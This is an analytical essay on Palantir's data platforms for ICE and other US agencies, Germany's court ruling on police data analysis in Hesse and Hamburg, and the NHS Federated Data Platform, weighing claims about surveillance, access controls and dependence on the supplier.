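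The exact limits on ICE's use of Medicaid data are still in dispute. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that the judge ordered 22 states and the Trump administration to agree on the scope of his injunction. He was unsure how it should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protects some immigrants who came to the country as children.

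The ruling is hard to apply in software because whether ICE may use a patient's address depends on the state and on the patient's immigration status. Permission checks like those Palantir offers could enforce the rule, but only if the recorded status is correct, and Palantir says ICE has a problem with out-of-date records.

### Who can open the app

ELITE reached officers' phones while ICE was rapidly hiring more than 12,000 people. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, an investigation for The Intercept, found that new officers could use the app before they had passed their background checks. The finding rests on accounts from five ICE officials in different regions, who said that the app was standard on every deportation officer's phone and that colleagues without completed checks were working in all their areas, some nearly a year after being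 hired. One officer from the hiring surge also said that new staff could open ELITE without full clearance. Neither DHS nor Palantir replied to The Intercept.

Five officials gave the same account, which is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it doesn't establish how many recruits had access or whether any misused it. The weakness was avoidable, since ICM suspended an account when its user's background check expired. FALCON had no automatic way to close accounts, according to a 2020 email that Biometric Update quoted. ICE kept FALCON running for years, although officials admitted that it did not fully meet federal security rules. As with human approval in AIP, the customer decides how strict the access controls are.

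DHS had also not published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE. These assessments explain what personal data a system uses and how the agency protects it. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* explains that the E-Government Act of 2002 requires one for new technology that collects personal information, so that agencies identify the risks before they start using a system. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told The Intercept that ELITE had not gone through the usual review.

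In September 2026 ELITE, Palantir's most controversial tool, still had no published assessment of its own. DHS might answer that ELITE grew out of ICM, which does have one, but that assessment was written for investigators' case files and would hardly lead the public to expect a map of home addresses from health insurance records. Palantir itself treated these assessments as a safeguard, and in 2025 its wiki page assured staff that the company was helping ICE to review and update them.

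### Protesters and voters

Two disclosures in October 2026 concerned people who were mostly not immigrants. Plaintiffs in a Maine class action allege that DHS agents put photographs and licence plates of people who had watched or protested against ICE into ICM, and marked some of them as a "threat to law enforcement" or a "professional protester". InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026) summarises the court papers and a *WIRED* report on them. Chen's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the protesters said such files infringe their right to free speech. DHS called the lawsuit baseless and denied having a database that tracks "domestic terrorists", which leaves open whether ordinary ICM case files contain the photographs.

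The second disclosure came from ICE's own records. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) quotes a July HSI report stating that voter data from six states were "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". DHS was searching for noncitizens who had voted illegally, but state voter rolls contain very few noncitizens, so nearly everyone in the data would be a citizen. The HSI report does not show that Palantir later loaded the records.

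Palantir says that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson thinks the voter documents contradict this, but that goes a little too far, because a contractor can load a file on a customer's instructions without deciding how anyone uses it. Still, a company whose staff enter the records does more than sell software, and it could notice that a tool for finding deportable immigrants was about to receive a list of voters.

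### More agencies and more data

Meanwhile Palantir's work was spreading through DHS. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was building a platform for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides on visas, green cards and citizenship. Palantir told its staff that the project would help officials identify fraudulent applications, which is a normal part of the agency's job. But USCIS had also referred dozens of people to ICE since September, so applying for a legal benefit could now lead to an arrest.

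In February 2026 DHS signed a purchasing agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, which makes it easier for its agencies to order the company's products. Like the Army's larger deal, it does not commit the department to spending that amount. In May ICE used the agreement to place a one-year order of up to $86.3 million to modernise the deportation branch's case management, almost three times the first payment for ImmigrationOS. HigherGov lists the order as having had "full and open competition", but it lists the same for the ICM order through which ICE bought ImmigrationOS without competition. In June ICE paid about $45.8 million more to modernise ICM.

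ICE was also buying more data to put into these systems. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported in August that the agency planned to spend millions of dollars on continued access to records from LexisNexis, a large data broker, partly for its deportation branch. More sources could correct an old address like the one in the invented example, but they also bring in people whose details no immigration agency ever collected.

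Most recently, ICE decided in October to move the system that tracks the security screening of visa applicants onto Foundry, cancelling the competition for a planned five-year support contract worth $5 million to $10 million, according to *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026). Tang, whose account relies on Kimery's, writes that the official justification published on 7 October gives no price or schedule and does not explain why ICE chose Palantir. A platform that already works is a sensible choice after the failure of RAVEn, but it won't fix the records. In 2022 the DHS inspector general found that 13 of 120 visa files lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions, and all three resulting recommendations were still open in October 2026.

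### Objections inside Palantir

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, during protests against ICE. In Palantir's internal chat, employees began to question the company's work. "In my opinion ICE are the bad guys," one wrote, according to *WIRED* reporting quoted by Futurism. Another objection was that the contracts might not be worth the damage to Palantir's reputation, a concern some shareholders also raised at the time.

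Management answered on the company wiki, according to *Palantir Defends Work With ICE to Staff Following Killing of Alex Pretti*. It acknowledged that ICE's increasingly visible operations were drawing attention to Palantir, but said the software could have "a real and positive impact" on enforcement by giving officers better information. It added on the same page that ICE had renewed the pilot for six months and was making the tracking of voluntary departures part of the targeting work.

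The 2025 wiki page had been more open about the limits of this defence, warning that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that Palantir could not address many of the risks, some of which it had accepted by agreeing to do the work. Better data does not address an employee's objection that ICE's policy is wrong, because accurate software carries out a bad policy more effectively. In WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys*, employees said that managers had once at least seemed open to criticism, but over the past year had often responded with philosophical speeches and a change of subject. One said that people were not really afraid to speak up against Karp, but doubted that it would achieve anything.

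## Joining citizens' records in the US, England and Germany

Palantir defends its software in much the same way whether the records belong to immigrants, taxpayers or hospital patients. The defence runs roughly as follows:

1. The customer already holds the data.
2. Palantir neither collects the data for itself nor sells it.
3. The law and the customer decide how to use the data.
4. Therefore, responsibility for any surveillance lies with the customer.

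The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a supplier bears no responsibility for uses it can foresee. Palantir doesn't act as if it believes this, since it refuses on principle to work for certain governments. The premises still matter, because critics would have little to object to if the software gave a government nothing it did not already have.

### The "master list" dispute

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", meaning records that one federal agency keeps and others cannot see. Its main requirement, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Great Big Ugly Surveillance State*, was that officials designated by the president get "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". The stated purpose was to fight fraud and waste, according to DataGovHub's *Review and Literature Guide of Trump’s “One Big Beautiful Dataset”*.

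On 30 May *The New York Times* reported that the administration had turned to Palantir to help carry out the order. The article's opening, as reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, said the order raised questions over whether Trump "might compile a master list of personal information on Americans". Others soon repeated this as fact. The libertarian Mises Institute wrote that Palantir was helping to put everything federal agencies knew about every citizen into one database. The Week's *Trump may team with a tech company to create a database* reported that the worry had spread to some of Trump's own supporters.

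Palantir called the *Times* report "blatantly untrue" and said that it "never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans". Snopes found no evidence that the company was compiling a master database, and concluded in *Is Palantir creating a national database of US citizens?* (2025) that both the *Times* and Palantir had left out relevant details. The word "unlawfully" limits Palantir's denial, because an executive order that tells agencies to share their records may make the sharing lawful.

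WIRED reported that Palantir's software works on top of data that customers keep and that the company is not a data broker, which supports Palantir on that narrow point. But WIRED had also reported in April 2025 that Palantir's engineers were working with the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, on a single gateway to the records of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

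The IRS's criminal investigators have used Palantir's software since 2018, before this project began. In 2026 WIRED described documents about another Palantir tool, meant to pick out the most promising cases for audits, tax collection and possible criminal investigation. Choosing whom to audit is a normal job for a tax authority, and better selection could spare honest taxpayers. But it also means that the software now helps decide which citizens the government looks at more closely, as well as storing what they filed.

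Karp dismissed the *Times* report on television and argued that Palantir would be the last platform anyone would choose for unlawful surveillance, presumably because it logs what users do. The Intercept (2025) responded with classified documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that showed Palantir's software helping the National Security Agency and its allies spy around the world. The documents are good evidence that the software is suitable for mass surveillance. They do not refute Karp's point about unlawful use, but a log deters only users who are breaking their employer's rules, not those whose employer has ordered the surveillance.

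### Why linked databases can replace a central one

Suppose the tax authority holds a man's income and address, the health department holds his treatment records and an immigration agency holds his visa status, each in its own database. An official with access to all three can enter his name and date of birth, and the software finds the matching records and shows them on one page, as a central database would. The official could also search for everyone with a low income, an expired visa and a recent hospital visit. The results depend on what the records contain and who may search them, and hardly at all on whether the records are stored in one database or three.

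Keeping the databases apart gives some protection. A thief who breaks into one does not get the others, and an agency can cut off access to its own. Permission checks like those in AIP can hide a patient's treatments from a tax inspector. But these protections work only if agencies are willing to refuse each other's requests, and Trump ordered them to share.

A 2025 transfer of tax records shows that a government can join citizens' records without a master list. ICE sent the IRS about 1.28 million names, and the IRS matched some 47,000 and returned addresses. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked further transfers, finding that they probably broke tax secrecy law. The law therefore decided how the government could use the data, as Palantir's defence assumes, but only after ICE had received the addresses.

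EFF made a similar point in 2026 about people who film or protest against immigration officers. One officer had scanned such people's faces and threatened to add them to a "nice little database". Palantir denied any involvement in such a database, and EFF replied that the denial left open what ICE could do with the company's other systems. In a letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) cited confidentiality and its contract terms as reasons for not being more specific, much as it had with its shareholders.

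### What the German court decided

German judges have given the closest scrutiny to the claim that the customer already holds the data. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham for its police and named it hessenDATA. The state argued that its police had valuable clues scattered across unconnected systems. It cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that had committed murders across Germany while the authorities failed to share what they knew.

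By the end of 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) lists the data that hessenDATA joined. Three police databases fed it automatically, including one that covered all proceedings and therefore included people who were only victims or witnesses. Police also added internal messages, the contents of seized phones and phone traffic data, some of which came from queries that return every phone near a particular mast. Records from other states and social networks did not flow in automatically, but officers could add them on request within legal limits.

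The police had obtained all of this data lawfully, but the court held that automated analysis of it interferes with the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their personal data. German law lets the state use data for the purpose for which it was collected and requires a new justification for a new purpose. According to the judges, that principle dates from a time when people did most of the reading and comparing, which limited what the state could learn. Software removes that limit and can reveal movements, habits and relationships that no single record contains.

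In a hypothetical case, a woman reports a burglary, and her phone later connects to a mast near a robbery because she lives on that street. She also once sold a car to a man whom police now suspect of the robbery. Each record is harmless, but together they make her look like an accomplice. The court was concerned about people like her, who have done nothing to attract suspicion but become targets because of how a computer combined the records.

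Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected to the laws in Hesse and Hamburg because they placed almost no limits on the data or methods used in automated analysis. It accepted that such analysis could help prevent serious crime and that no less intrusive method worked as well. It did not ban the software or rule on Palantir's conduct. The court's press release on the ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), sets out a sliding scale in which greater intrusion needs stronger grounds.

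| What the law lets police do | When they may do it |
|---|---|
| Search broad data with powerful methods that can build profiles of people | When there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty |
| Carry out a less intrusive analysis, with narrower data or simpler methods | When there is an identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or on weaker grounds if something especially important is at risk |
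| Learn no more than slow work by hand would reveal, or only locate dangerous places | Possibly whenever the use fits the rules on the data's original purpose |

An "identifiable danger" means that facts already point to a particular threat. Hesse's police told the court that they used the system more cautiously than the law required, starting from an actual or suspected offence. The judges still found the power unconstitutional because they assessed what the law permitted, including methods that were not yet available. About 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases had relied on that power.

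Hamburg's provision, which its police had never used, became void at once. Hesse could keep its own until 30 September 2023. In the meantime, its officers needed specific facts suggesting a particularly serious crime and reason to expect similar ones, had to explain each use in writing, and could not include data from phone surveillance or undercover informants. Hesse then rewrote its law and kept the software.

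Other states took the ruling as instructions for using Palantir lawfully. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a new legal basis for the state's own system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria's parliament passed one in 2024. North Rhine-Westphalia was already using Palantir, and Baden-Württemberg became the fourth state to permit such analysis when it changed its police law in November 2025. All four still had such laws at the start of 2026. The dispute is now over whether the new limits are tight enough. The Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin group that litigates such cases, challenged Bavaria's law at the Constitutional Court in July 2025.

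Supporters cite results as well as legal permission. A police union official said the software had helped to reconstruct the movements of the man who attacked the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024. In a 2025 poll, 51% of respondents supported using Palantir's software at the federal level too, despite much critical coverage. Cases like the Munich attack show that the software can help police, but the states have not published a comparison of how many crimes it helped solve and how many innocent people it led police to investigate.

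The ruling supports Palantir in one respect, since the court told legislators, not the supplier, to set the limits. But it greatly weakens the argument that joining records is harmless because the government already has them. The court's reasoning implies that joining records is itself an act of surveillance and needs its own justification.

### The NHS platform

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a much better reason than most of Palantir's customers to join records, because a hospital planning an operation may have to look in several systems to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatre is free. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the service nationally, gave a group of companies led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform.

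Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of parliament, describes the platform as a layer above existing systems that connects data such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and discharge plans without copying everything into one national database. Each hospital trust and regional planning board has its own version and is the legal controller of the data in it. NHS England runs a separate national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before they share data with it.

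On paper, this design meets the privacy objection better than the American and original German arrangements did, because its purposes are narrower and the people who decide on access are mostly those already treating the patient. But the public could not easily check the terms. When NHS England first published the contract, campaigners counted 417 of its 586 pages as completely blacked out. Some secrecy about prices and security is normal, but hiding so much of an agreement about patient records was a poor way to persuade people that NHS England was firmly in charge.

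Doctors who oppose the platform mostly object to the company. Thiel, its chairman and a large shareholder, said in 2023 that the British public's affection for the NHS was "Stockholm syndrome". Doctors' Association UK, the health charity Medact and other groups want the NHS to exclude companies linked to the war in Gaza, violent deportations or mass surveillance, according to their joint statement, Just Treatment's *FDP contract will end, but government refuses to kick Palantir out* (2026). Someone can hold that view without believing that Palantir misuses patient data. Distrust of the company becomes a medical problem if it leads patients to tell their doctors less.

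The NHS and campaigners also disagree about whether the platform works, and the evidence is weak on both sides. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported NHS figures showing that a hospital tool had cut delays by as much as 28%. *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* (Adshead, 2026) reported that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before. These figures could both be true, because "as much as" describes the best result and the campaigners' figure implies that about 70% of the hospitals did at least as many procedures as before. Staffing and strikes also affect how many patients a hospital treats, so researchers would have to compare these hospitals with similar ones that did not use the software to measure its effect.

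Some trusts have contradicted the NHS's claims about how many of them benefited from the platform. Medact collected answers to more than 100 freedom of information requests and gave them to *The Guardian*. NHS England had listed 137 trusts as live on the platform, but 29 of those it described as benefiting said they were not using it or any of its applications. One of them, University Hospitals of North Midlands, said it did not intend to introduce the platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *Palantir NHS Data Platform* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* that NHS England then deleted the list.

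By October 2026 some trusts had also stopped using the platform's waiting-list tools. This is stronger evidence against the tools than a trust never adopting them, because these trusts had tried them. But it does not show that the tools fail everywhere, and hospitals with good systems of their own have less to gain from a new one.

On 16 November the health minister, James Frith, told parliament that the contract would continue for two more years and end in March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Palantir welcomed it as "good news for patients and for the NHS" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The opposing groups wanted the government to leave the contract in 2027, arguing that two more years would make Palantir harder to remove.

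The timetable gives them some reason to worry. Frith expects the search for a new supplier to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts after September 2027, it will finish after the contract ends, and even a July start would leave only about three months to move hospitals to a new system. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London is due to deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to help choose the replacement.

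### Dependence on an American supplier

Frith's main reason for changing course was "over-dependence" rather than a breach of privacy. If a British company ran the same platform, the worry about relying on a foreign supplier would disappear, but worries about who sees patients' records would remain, and the NHS could still find it hard to leave. In June 2026 members of parliament had called reliance on the American firm a weakness, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*.

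A hospital that left Palantir would have to rebuild its applications and the links between its systems so, as with Poland's army, owning the data does not remove this dependence. NHS England and Palantir say the contract guards against this, and Stan reports that the next contract will emphasise open standards. Foreign companies may still bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

The German judges warned that private or foreign suppliers might let third parties gain access to police data undetected. Experts at the Fraunhofer research institute examined Palantir's source code for Bavaria and found no hidden way into the version they reviewed. Their review cannot rule out access through a later update or a legal order. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even on servers abroad. How much Palantir could hand over would depend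 on whether it controlled the data or the customer alone held the encryption keys.

Other European customers have reconsidered using Palantir. A planned contract with London's police came to a halt in May 2026, and a settlement followed in October. In June 2026, France decided to replace Palantir's software after years of looking for a French alternative. Its domestic intelligence service had used the software since 2016, having bought it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when it needed a working system quickly.

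The magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025 that Palantir had spent years trying to sell its software to Swiss authorities, and that army experts had warned that the US government might gain access to the data. Palantir disputed the reporting and went to court in Zurich to make the magazine print its reply. This kind of claim is not for damages, and Swiss courts can grant it without deciding which account is true.
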